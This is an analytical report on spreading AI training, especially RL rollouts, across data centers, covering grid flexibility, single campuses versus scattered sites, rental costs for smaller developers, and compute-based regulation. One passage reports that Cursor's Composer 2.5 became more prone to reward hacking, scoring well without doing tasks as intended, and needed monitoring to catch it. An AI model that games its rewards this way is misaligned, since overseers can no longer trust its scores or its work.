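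*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field test on 96 GPUs in London, which drew 130 kilowatts while running fine-tuning, other training and batch generation. In one surprise emergency drill, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In others, it held cuts of 10% to 40% for 2 to 10 hours by slowing or delaying less urgent jobs. It met all of its more than 200 power targets. The test did not include RL, the cluster was tiny, and several of the researchers work for Emerald AI, whose software controlled it.

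Pretraining can also reduce its power use, so flexibility is not unique to RL. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates four pretraining clusters that slow their chips to as little as 76% of normal speed when wind power is low. In *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026), a simulated site with 1,100 megawatts of IT capacity still delivers about 94% of its peak training throughput despite power cuts.

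RL has the advantage that one rollout site can shut down completely while the others continue at full speed, without waiting for it or taking over its work. In a 1-gigawatt RL run with a power ratio of 5, the rollout workers could cut their power use by as much as 833 megawatts. If they all shut down, the learner would soon run out of rollouts, but it could stay on and resume training as soon as the workers restarted.

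A pause makes unfinished rollouts staler. If one site stops for two hours while the learner keeps updating every five minutes, the site's unfinished rollouts are 24 updates behind when it returns, far too stale for ordinary GRPO to use safely. The developer can move them to other sites before the pause, as Wu and colleagues do, or discard them.

The rules for flexible connections can also be strict. According to Holland & Knight, a data center on PJM's proposed services would have to show that it can reduce its power use within five minutes. A first failure to comply would suspend its service for 120 days, and a second would end it. A proposed service from the Southwest Power Pool would cut a site's grid power to zero whenever the local electricity price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour. That could happen often, so even rollout workers, which are easy to pause, might sit idle too much of the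 time to justify the cost of their chips.

### What spreading out does not relieve

Moving rollout workers to other sites does not reduce the total electricity a run needs. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). It expects supply to become tight from 2027, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports. Most of the 23 plants in Epoch AI's design are in PJM's region, so a run spread across them would still compete for the same limited supply. The developer can escape a regional shortage only by choosing sites on different grids or adding new power plants.

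A run spread across many sites also needs as many chips as a run at one site. Epoch AI estimated that the 3.7 million GPUs in its design would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips then in use. If the run paused regularly, it would need even more chips to finish in the same time.

Every site also needs its own permits, and a fiber network that crosses state lines needs additional ones. Smaller sites can also face review. The Texas audit covered data centers of any size, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), and state law requires large projects to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. New York's grid operator has proposed counting sites within two miles of each other as one if they are on the same part of the grid.

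Other places have also paused data centers. New York began a year-long halt in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, DCD reports. A developer with rollout sites in several states would lose only part of its planned capacity to any one of these pauses, unless the pause blocked the site meant for the learner.

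## Judging whether one giant campus still gives an edge

A developer that can get enough power in one place still has to decide whether to put all its chips there, because a single campus and scattered sites each have some advantages unrelated to electricity. The companies with the most chips are currently building both.

### What one campus does better

A giant campus's best-known advantage is its internal network. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each of its Fairwater data centers can connect hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs in one network, at 800 gigabits a second between GPUs. Microsoft gave the buildings two stories to shorten the cables. Google can connect 134,000 of its TPU chips inside one data center. Koley and Singh put the capacity between two halves of that network at up to 47 petabits a second in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (2026).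 That is nearly eight times the capacity of each link in Epoch AI's design for pretraining across 23 sites.

Such a network is worth less to a developer that spends more of its compute on rollouts.

A single large campus also protects a developer against changes in training methods. Epoch AI points out that one site can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need constant communication, which distant sites can't run. RL and synthetic data currently favor dispersed training, but a new technique could reverse that. This is a good reason to own one large campus, though a developer that has one can still put additional chips elsewhere.

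A single campus is also simpler to operate. Long links between sites can fail, and Epoch AI says that dispersed training complicates scheduling, synchronization and saving checkpoints. These problems are less serious in RL, because a failed link to a rollout site does not stop the run.

Security also favors a single campus. Every rollout site holds a complete copy of the policy, so a company with ten sites must protect ten sets of buildings, networks and staff. After a model's release, the company may copy it to many data centers anyway to serve customers, so the advantage applies mainly to unreleased models, including any still in RL.

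Like a campus, scattered sites can also serve users when they aren't training, as Cursor showed when it borrowed GPUs from its commercial service during quiet hours. The campus's only advantage is that it can switch to pretraining.

### What scattered sites do better

Many developers, including Cursor, can't find one block of GPUs big enough for a whole run. Fireworks AI argues that RL lets them use scattered GPUs instead, but concedes that a giant cluster can be the right choice for synchronous pretraining.

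Temporary capacity can also help pretraining. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes an experiment on a 2-billion-weight model in which extra learners were available for only part of the run, as they might be at night. When the number of learners rose from four to eight during those periods, training took 25% less time for the same total computation. With ordinary data parallelism, training took 2% longer because of delays in adding distant machines and averaging gradients with them. Test scores were about the same either way.

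Spreading a run across sites also limits the damage from a local outage. Microsoft's Atlanta campus has no on-site generators or battery backup for its GPUs, because the company considers the local grid reliable enough. This saves money, but a grid failure would stop every GPU there. The outage would matter much less if the campus held only some of a run's rollout workers.

Failures of single chips are far more common than failures of whole sites, and protecting against them doesn't require placing chips at distant sites. In the Decoupled DiLoCo simulations with 150,000 chips, ordinary data parallelism spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 98% for eight separate learners, which could all be on the same campus.

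Large synchronous jobs also make power use swing, because all the GPUs compute and then wait at the same time. To smooth this out, Microsoft runs extra work in the gaps, limits the GPUs' power and stores energy on site. Rollout workers finish at different times, so a fleet of them should cause smaller swings.

The biggest advantage of scattered sites is that a developer can add chips wherever power becomes available first. Koley and Singh, who work on Google's infrastructure, say Google distributes AI work across campuses because moving electricity is far harder than moving data. Some developers instead generate power on campus. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that in November 2026 Texas permitted a 2,582-megawatt gas plant at Stargate Frontier, a campus under construction for OpenAI. Large on-site plants like this one weaken the case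 for scattering, provided the developer can get the permits and the gas.

### Pretraining over private fiber

Google was already pretraining across data centers in 2023, so RL is not the only reason developers can now use several sites. *Gemini* (2023) explains that Google trained Gemini Ultra on large groups of TPUs in multiple data centers. Each group divided the model among its own chips, and the groups averaged their gradients over Google's network. Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, told DataCenter Dynamics that the run used several sites, with several clusters at each, but did not say how many.

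Google again used synchronous data parallelism across data centers for Gemini 2.5, with several groups of 8,960 chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips were computing 93.4% of the time, with the rest spent recovering from failures. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97% on a similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Both generations trained across data centers, and the later run used more chips, which makes failures more frequent, so the drop does not show that distance reduced efficiency. Epoch AI says the Gemini 2.5 buildings were close together, so the run is weak evidence about links between distant cities.

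A test by Nvidia covered a known distance. The company trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago. It then repeated the test with half of the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The sites combined their gradients in three stages:

1. The GPUs at each site added up their gradients, so that each GPU held the site's total for one slice of the model.
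2. Each GPU exchanged its slice with the other site and added the two totals.
3. The GPUs at each site shared the finished slices with one another.

The gradient of the whole model therefore crossed the long link only once in each direction. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 680 gigabytes. The software also sent the data in chunks while the GPUs were still computing, which hid much of the delay.

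The two-site run reached more than 96% of the single-site speed. The GPUs ran at 49% of their maximum calculation rate, compared with 51% at one site. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as light needs to travel 2,000 kilometers through fiber, so planners would do better to measure the delay than to calculate it from a map.

Nvidia, which sells the GPUs and develops the software, does not give the link's capacity. The test was also small. A cluster ten times as large would finish the same batch in about a tenth of the time, leaving much less time to hide the exchange.

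Microsoft has the most ambitious plans for linking sites. Its Atlanta campus started operating in October 2025 and connects to the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away, according to GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs says the network of sites supports a single training job. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says training now takes more than two data centers' worth of infrastructure. The article says the availability of land and power makes it necessary to spread the work.

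Neither Microsoft announcement names a model trained across the two campuses. The first data center in Wisconsin was not finished until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The two campuses are therefore very unlikely to have trained a large model together by November 2025, when Microsoft announced the link.

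Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google's network can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, but they do not describe a run of that size.

| Case | Kind of training | Locations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Synchronous pretraining | Several sites, distances undisclosed | Finished model |
| Gemini 2.5 | Synchronous pretraining | Several data centers, close together according to Epoch AI | Finished model |
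| Nvidia's 340-billion-weight test | Synchronous pretraining | Two sites, 1,000 kilometers apart | Speed test |
| Google DeepMind's 12-billion-weight model | Pretraining with Decoupled DiLoCo | Four US regions | Research run |
| Composer 2 | RL | Three or four clusters around the world | Finished model |
| Fairwater | Pretraining, RL and other work | Wisconsin and Atlanta | Announced link, no named model |
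| Google's million-TPU cluster | Training in general | Several sites | Stated capability |

A link between two campuses is not evidence that a company has spread its RL across them, because the company may have built the link for pretraining. A company with enough private fiber could stop relying on a single campus even if it did no RL. RL makes the biggest difference to developers without such fiber, since rollout sites need only ordinary links.

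### What the largest companies are building

All of the largest developers use or are building giant campuses. Epoch AI predicted this because it expected companies to prefer the simplicity of one campus and to split a training run across sites only when they had no other option.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has concentrated its chips around Memphis. The regional utility has connected Colossus 2 to its grid, as Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says this will add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm the figure. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* describes plans for two more sites nearby in Southaven, Mississippi, one for training and the other for serving models. With them, Musk expects Colossus 2 to have about 1.2 million GPUs by the end of 2026. His numbers need checking,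 since when he announced a gigawatt of capacity earlier, satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts.

A "single campus" can also span several properties in two states, as Colossus 2 does. A few miles of fiber add so little delay that the distinction between one site and several is a matter of degree.

OpenAI is using several giant campuses. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Abilene campus in Texas by September 10, 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at about 618 megawatts. Epoch AI believes the last two opened around November 1, but Oracle has not confirmed this. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that another campus will have computing power equal to 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in late 2028. That is about 25 times the computing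 power of xAI's RL job on 200,000 GPUs, if those were H100s.

OpenAI has also agreed to rent 457 megawatts from the cloud company TensorWave, spread across several smaller data centers that should open between early 2027 and early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. OpenAI could use them for rollouts, or just as well to serve customers.

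Anthropic has capacity at the New Carlisle campus in Indiana and also rents all of Colossus 1, xAI's older Memphis site. The lease covers more than 220,000 GPUs and costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*. The two sites are hundreds of miles apart, and it is not public whether Anthropic trains any model on both.

Meta plans to expand its Hyperion campus in Louisiana to 5 gigawatts. Heffernan's article says 1,632 megawatts were already operating there in October 2026. The article is enthusiastic about such projects and takes its Hyperion figures from Epoch AI's database through another website. That figure is probably a mistake, because it would have made Hyperion by far the largest site in the world, while Epoch AI's own rankings that autumn put Colossus 2 first and later New Carlisle.

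These plans show that companies still find giant campuses worth building. They are much weaker evidence of an advantage in RL, because a company might build a campus to pretrain models, serve users or rent it to others.

No public evidence shows how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI divides its RL between sites. xAI's 200,000-GPU job matches the size of Colossus 1 after its first expansion, so xAI probably ran it all there. But Colossus 1 was xAI's main campus at the time, so this is weak evidence of what a company with several large sites would do. Google has a separate chip for serving models and RL, the TPU 8i, which would make it easier to put rollout workers outside the pretraining cluster. Google has not said whether it does this.

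### How to judge a particular campus

A useful comparison is between the campus and the same number of chips at the scattered sites a developer could actually get.

**1. Estimate how much of the work needs the fast network.** If a share $f$ of all chip-hours goes to RL, and the generation ratio measured in chip-hours is $r$, then pretraining and the learner together take up

$$(1-f) + \frac{f}{1+r}$$

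of the total.

| Generation ratio | RL is 20% of chip-hours | RL is 50% | RL is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 33% |

If RL takes up only half the chip-hours, more than half the work needs tight coupling even at a ratio of 5. A developer that starts from someone else's pretrained model, as Cursor did, can leave out that model's pretraining.

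**2. How does the largest tightly coupled job compare with the campus?** Pretraining and RL usually happen one after the other, so the campus only has to fit the pretraining job or the RL learner, whichever is larger. If that job needs 300 megawatts, the fast network on the rest of a 1-gigawatt campus is of little use to the run, though the developer may still want the rest for a second pretraining job.

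**3. Measuring the links to the other sites.** The next table assumes a trillion-weight model, with an RL update every 5 minutes and a pretraining update every 5 seconds.

| What the sites exchange | Link speed needed | What can leave the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Delta updates | 0.6 gigabits a second | Rollout workers |
| Full weights | 29 gigabits a second | Rollout workers |
| The learner's gradients | 1,070 gigabits a second | Part of the learner |
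| Pretraining gradients | 3,200 to 64,000 gigabits a second | Part of pretraining |

The third row allows 15 seconds for each exchange. In the last row, the lower figure assumes that the sites overlap the entire exchange with computation. The higher figure assumes that all work stops during the exchange, which is allowed a quarter of a second. The table leaves out returning rollouts and expert choices. A site in either of the last two rows also needs a complete learner.

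**4. Compare the dates when power will be available.** Suppose the scattered sites open $d$ months before the campus, with the same number of chips, but do only a share $e$ of the useful work that the campus would do in the same time. The campus catches up in total work after

$$t = d\,\frac{e}{1-e}$$

months of operation.

| Efficiency of the scattered sites | Campus opens 1 month later | Campus opens 1 year later |
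|---|---|---|
| 96%, as in Nvidia's two-site test | 2 years | 24 years |
| 91%, AuroraRL's worst result | 10 months | 10 years |
| 67%, the older estimate for DiLoCo across 8 sites | 2 months | 2 years |

With efficient links, a campus that opens a year late will not catch up before its chips are obsolete. The calculation assumes that chips are available as soon as each site has power. If chips are the bottleneck, opening the buildings earlier does not help.

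**5. Value in other uses.** A campus keeps much of its value if the owner can pretrain on it, serve users from it or rent it out when RL does not need it. The Colossus leases show that large customers will pay for whole blocks of GPUs. To isolate the value of concentration, the developer should compare what customers would pay for those chips on one campus with what they would pay for the same chips at several smaller sites. Customers have reason to pay more for a giant campus if they want to pretrain a model, but should pay little extra if they only want to serve a finished one.

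## Judging whether smaller developers can now reach the frontier

RL lets a developer without a giant campus rent scattered GPUs for its rollouts. Whether a smaller developer can match the best models depends on how much of the total cost this lowers and how much computing power it can get.

### What a frontier reasoning model costs

Developers rarely publish the full cost of a model, so the table shows where the money goes without giving amounts.

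| Part of the cost | What the money buys | Effect of dispersing the rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining | None |
| RL compute, learner | Tightly coupled GPUs | Same price, but the developer can look for a smaller cluster |
| RL compute, rollouts | GPUs that generate attempts | Cheaper and easier to find |
| Environments and data | Tasks, checkers and sandboxes | Sandboxes can run anywhere, but designing tasks costs the same |
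| Staff | Researchers and engineers | None, or slightly higher because the software is more complicated |
| Failed experiments | Chips and salaries for runs that lead nowhere | Cheaper if they are RL runs on rented GPUs |

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into this base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Cursor's own training took 85% of the compute budget, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports. If both figures count the base in the same way, Cursor's own training grew from about 3 to about 5.7 times the compute of the base.

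Neither figure includes salaries, task design, or failed experiments at either company. Task design can take a lot of work. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and Cursor found that this made the model more prone to reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Cursor needed monitoring tools to find these cases, and would have needed them wherever the rollouts ran.

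### How much dispersal saves

Ruan and colleagues compared rental prices for 16 GPUs in early 2026.

| GPUs | Price per hour | Minimum rental | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, reserved cluster at AWS | $32 | 24 hours | 3,200 gigabits a second |
| 16 H100s, reserved cluster at Lambda | $38 | 1 week | 3,200 gigabits a second |
| 16 H100s, split between two clouds | $27 | 1 hour | 1 gigabit a second |
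| 8 H100s and 8 A100s, split between two clouds | $26 | 1 hour | 1 gigabit a second |
| 16 H100s at Google Cloud that Google may take back | About $64 | 1 hour | 3,200 gigabits a second |

With only H100s, the scattered GPUs cost 16% less than the cheaper reserved cluster. The choice of provider can affect the price more than the network does, since Google's interruptible machines cost twice as much as AWS's reserved ones.

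Minimum rental periods matter more for short experiments. A 48-hour test costs about $1,300 on the scattered H100s and $1,540 at AWS. At Lambda, the developer has to pay for a full week, which costs about $6,400.

Ruan and colleagues also calculated how many tokens a dollar buys in RL. For Qwen3-8B, 4 H100s and 8 A100s from different clouds cost $15.88 an hour and processed about 15,900 tokens a second. A reserved block of 8 H100s cost $19.92 an hour and would process an estimated 16,500 tokens a second. The scattered GPUs processed 1.21 times as many tokens per dollar, which made each token 17% cheaper. For Qwen3-14B, they processed 1.59 times as many per dollar, which made each token 37% cheaper.

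Much of the larger saving comes from how providers rent out clusters. The 14-billion-weight model needed the equivalent of 12 H100s, but reserved clusters came in blocks of 8, so the comparison uses the cost of 16 for the single site. If a developer could reserve exactly 12, the advantage would fall to about 1.19. A saving of around 17% is therefore a better guide for large runs, where rounding up to a whole block adds little.

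ECHO-2's savings also varied a lot, from 33–36% compared with systems that ran entirely on A100s to 4.6% ($1,826 instead of $1,914) compared with PRIME-RL. Song, Chen and colleagues warn against treating the two results as equivalent, because PRIME-RL already separates rollouts from the learner.

The saving was small because it took more than seven consumer cards to replace one H100, which nearly cancelled out their lower rental price. ECHO-2's 76 consumer cards cost $26.60 an hour, and PRIME-RL's 10 H100s cost $29. With the learner included, the totals are $49.80 and $52.20 an hour, a difference of 4.6%.

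The effect on a whole project is smaller still. If RL compute makes up 30% of the budget, cutting its cost by 17% lowers the total by about 5%, and cutting it by 36% lowers the total by about 11%.

### Savings and barriers

A 17% saving may let a developer who can almost afford a run start it, but not one who has a tenth of the money. As a realistic example, suppose a developer trains a model like Composer 2 with 290 GPUs in the learner, as estimated earlier, and five times as many for rollouts. At the prices Ruan and colleagues give for one provider, Hyperbolic, an H100 costs about $2.49 an hour in a reserved cluster and $1.94 without the fast network.

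| Monthly cost | Everything in one reserved cluster | Rollouts on scattered GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, 290 GPUs | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Rollout workers, 1,450 GPUs | $2.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | $3.1 million | $2.5 million |

Few companies could pay $2.5 million a month but not $3.1 million. Dispersal removes a real barrier when nobody will rent out 1,740 GPUs in one place. The developer only has to find a block of 290 and can get the rest from several providers. Cursor had trouble getting enough GPUs in one place for Composer 2.

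Neither total includes the cost of a base model. A developer who starts from published weights avoids that cost, which saves far more than spreading the rollouts across data centers.

### Cursor before and after SpaceX

Cursor is the strongest case for the claim that spreading training across sites lets smaller companies compete, since it trained a trillion-parameter model in scattered clusters and sold it to professional programmers. But it depended on Moonshot's pretraining of the base model, Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says Cursor compared candidate base models on predicting Cursor's own code, knowledge of programming, and keeping track of a program's state. Cursor then continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code, before starting RL.

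An experiment in the report suggests that RL is more productive when it starts from a better base model. Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it. A developer with a weak base model should therefore expect less from the same number of rollouts.

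Cursor's later models moved away from both the borrowed base and the scattered clusters.

| Model | Released or announced | Starting point | Where Cursor trained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | RL on GPUs in three regions |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | The same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint | Unclear |
| A larger model | May and June 2026 | From scratch | Colossus 2 |
| Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI | July 2026 | Not disclosed | SpaceXAI's infrastructure |

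SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is SpaceX's AI division. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for joint work, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). When it announced the partnership, Cursor said it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", and would now use xAI's Colossus. The purchase took effect on August 14, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

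When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a significantly larger model with SpaceXAI on Colossus 2, using 10 times as much total compute. Its co-founder later put the figure at 10 to 20 times, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. The model has more than 1.5 trillion weights, and Cursor pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026).

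Grok 4.5 may be this model or a close relative. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, calls it the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. SpaceXAI says it used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs.

Cursor was not a small company by then. Its annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of April, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*, and it had raised $2.3 billion in one funding round in 2025. But SpaceX's capital spending that year was $20.7 billion, nine times the size of that round, and the largest part went to AI.

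Dispersed RL gave Cursor a working product in Composer 2, so the sale doesn't show that the method failed. Cursor also relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with their programming tools, and The Decoder suggests that this competition made a wealthy owner more attractive. Still, even with its revenue and experience of dispersed RL, Cursor concluded that it needed a giant campus to go further. Its next step was to pretrain a model from scratch, which scattered rollout clusters can't do.

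### Fireworks AI's argument

Fireworks AI takes the opposite view. It argues that the belief that frontier RL needs giant clusters makes it look like a market for only a handful of companies and discourages teams that could compete. It says delta updates let these teams use the scattered GPUs they already have.

Independent measurements confirm Fireworks' claim that delta updates are small. Fireworks also concedes that the learner needs tightly coupled hardware. But its argument covers only RL and doesn't include a budget for a complete model. A team that follows Fireworks' advice still needs a base model, a learner, good tasks and people who can run the system.

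Fireworks also sells the rollout service it recommends, so it gains if more companies try frontier RL. Its main example is Composer 2, a run for which it was a supplier. Cursor's turn to Colossus makes Composer 2 weaker evidence that scattered capacity is enough to reach the frontier, but doesn't weaken the evidence that scattered capacity works.

### Networks of outside machines

A group without a large cluster could also try to pretrain a base model on machines that many owners contribute over the internet. In a December 2025 study, Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism over home connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second. But DiLoCo and compression reduce the traffic so much that Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to be the main limit.

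Epoch AI's worked example starts with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect pretrained over the internet. Stronger compression would allow a run with about 64 times as much compute, and sending data during computation would allow a further factor of 4. Together, these would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, still far below the largest runs. Epoch AI's optimism about closing the remaining gap therefore depends on combining methods that nobody has yet tested together at that scale.

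Getting enough machines is harder. The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for frontier runs. But by the end of 2025, these runs had used only about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, released that year. Epoch AI estimates that if both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in the middle of 2031.

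The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful calculations a second, roughly as many as 1,500 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center performs 300 times as many, which implies about 500,000 H100s. The study gives 300,000 H100s for the largest site, which would reduce the gap to about 200 times.

The largest sites have grown since then. Cursor says Colossus 2 has computing power equal to a million H100s, which at the same efficiency is about 660 times Templar's speed in December 2025. If Templar's network had grown twentyfold a year, the gap would have fallen to about 40 times by November 2026. That later gap is an extrapolation, and the Colossus 2 figure comes from Cursor, which SpaceX now owns.

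To estimate how large an internet network could become, Epoch AI looked at two earlier ones. Folding@home let volunteers donate computing time to simulate proteins, and Bitcoin pays the owners of its machines.

| Network | Size | What a similar AI network could train | Compared with Templar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second | A model with about as much compute as GPT-4, in 100 days | About 3 times |
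| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of equipment | A frontier model, with about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations | About 400 times |

Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much equipment people will buy if a network pays them enough. An AI network would need a comparable source of income. Templar has already reached a third of Folding@home's peak, so a network that relies on volunteers may have little room left to grow.

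Epoch AI estimates more generally that today's largest networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times. With longer runs, this would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much compute, and Epoch AI says the current growth could last 3 to 6 years. But at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than 3 years, so growth would have to slow to last that long.

Epoch AI concludes that networks training models over the internet are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Even with equal compute, their models would be somewhat worse because of the methods used to reduce network traffic. RL is easier for these networks because outside contributors only have to generate rollouts, but INTELLECT-2, which was trained this way, started from a model that a large company had already trained.

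### Who owns the rest of the world's compute

The world's supply of AI chips seems to leave a lot of room for newcomers. Epoch AI counted computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s across Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, with less than 2% of it at the largest site. It also says a significant fraction of the total could be idle for long periods.

The other 98% is at other sites, but it doesn't necessarily belong to other companies. A company with ten sites of that size would own almost a fifth of the total. The study gives no breakdown by owner. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips mainly for their own data centers, so they control much of that part of the total.

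Rental capacity doesn't always go to small developers. Bloomberg reports that SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Owners can also use idle chips for their own rollouts or to serve customers, and they can use scattered chips through the same methods as outsiders.

If a tenth of the compute in the 2025 count had been available to smaller developers, they would have had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s. A network would have needed 19% of that share to match the largest site at the time, and 64% to match Colossus 2 as Cursor describes it. The world's total compute has grown since the count, but so have the largest companies' plans. Epoch AI expects the New Mexico campus planned for OpenAI to equal 5.1 million H100s in 2028, about a third of all the compute in the 2025 count.

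### How close a smaller developer can get

Smaller developers can now build competitive specialized models. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of programming agents, compared with 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both at high effort settings. A task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5's fast version and $4.14 with Opus 4.7. The prices are weak evidence of training costs, since a company can sell a model at a loss, but the scores are good evidence that RL on a published base can bring a specialized model close to the best general ones.

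A new company would still find Cursor's run hard to copy. Cursor had engineers, money and a product from which it could learn what programmers ask for. It also needed Moonshot to publish a strong base model. Spreading the work across data centers made the run easier to carry out, but the open weights did more to make it possible. A company that depends on published weights has no control over when the next ones appear.

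**Followers**, general models that trail the best ones by some months, cost more because they must be good at many kinds of task. A smaller developer can produce one if it can afford broad RL and a recent open base model is available. Spreading that RL across data centers lowers its cost a little. Networks of computers linked over the internet may eventually be able to train the base model too, and Epoch AI expects these networks not to trail very far behind as chips and training methods improve.

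A company that trains its own base model needs far more compute and may still trail the leading developers. Elon Musk called Grok 4.5, which was trained on tens of thousands of the newest GPUs, "roughly comparable to Opus 4.7", according to The Tech Portal's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first AI model built with Cursor* (2026). This was SpaceXAI's internal assessment. If that assessment is right, Grok 4.5 was still slightly behind, because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.8.

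**The frontier itself** remains out of reach for smaller developers. kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), a commentary written when the partnership began, says the compute needed to compete with the best models costs billions, "if you can even get the compute". Spreading rollouts across data centers does not reduce the cost of pretraining. At Hyperbolic's reserved price, renting the 100,000 GPUs that Cursor used for pretraining would cost about $180 million a month, nearly 60 times as much as the RL run in the example above.

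This could change if published base models stayed close to the best private ones and most of the remaining cost went into rollouts. A smaller developer would then need much less hardware that is tightly coupled. It would still have to pay for the rollouts, and the largest companies can buy more of them.

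## Checking rules that assume training happens in a few large places

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a government can in principle keep track of all of them. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on this, and some also assume that training happens in a few big data centers. Spreading RL across many sites weakens the assumption about data centers much more than the one about companies.

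### The argument for regulating compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for regulating AI through its computing power, or compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, while compute comes from physical chips. They list four properties that make it a practical thing to regulate:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips, in data centers that use a lot of power.
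- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- **Quantifiability.** Anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** A handful of companies control key steps in making the chips.

A government that can see and count the chips can find out who is training large models, steer compute toward uses it favors, and cut off developers who break the rules.

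Sastry and colleagues warned that training methods with less communication could let developers split a run among several smaller data centers, making it harder to tell which data centers matter. They expected this to be less of a problem at the frontier. The compute needed for any fixed level of ability falls each year, but the compute needed for the best model keeps rising, so the best models would still come from a few developers.

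### Which premises dispersed RL weakens

The argument combines four premises, and dispersal does not affect them equally.

| Premise | One company, ten large sites | Permissionless run, thousands of small machines |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model takes a huge amount of compute | Still true | Still true |
| Few organizations can supply that much | Still true | Could fail if enough owners join |
| The chips are at a few sites | Weaker, since only the learner has to stay together | False for the rollouts |
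| Outsiders can see those sites | Mostly true, because each site is still large | False for the rollouts |

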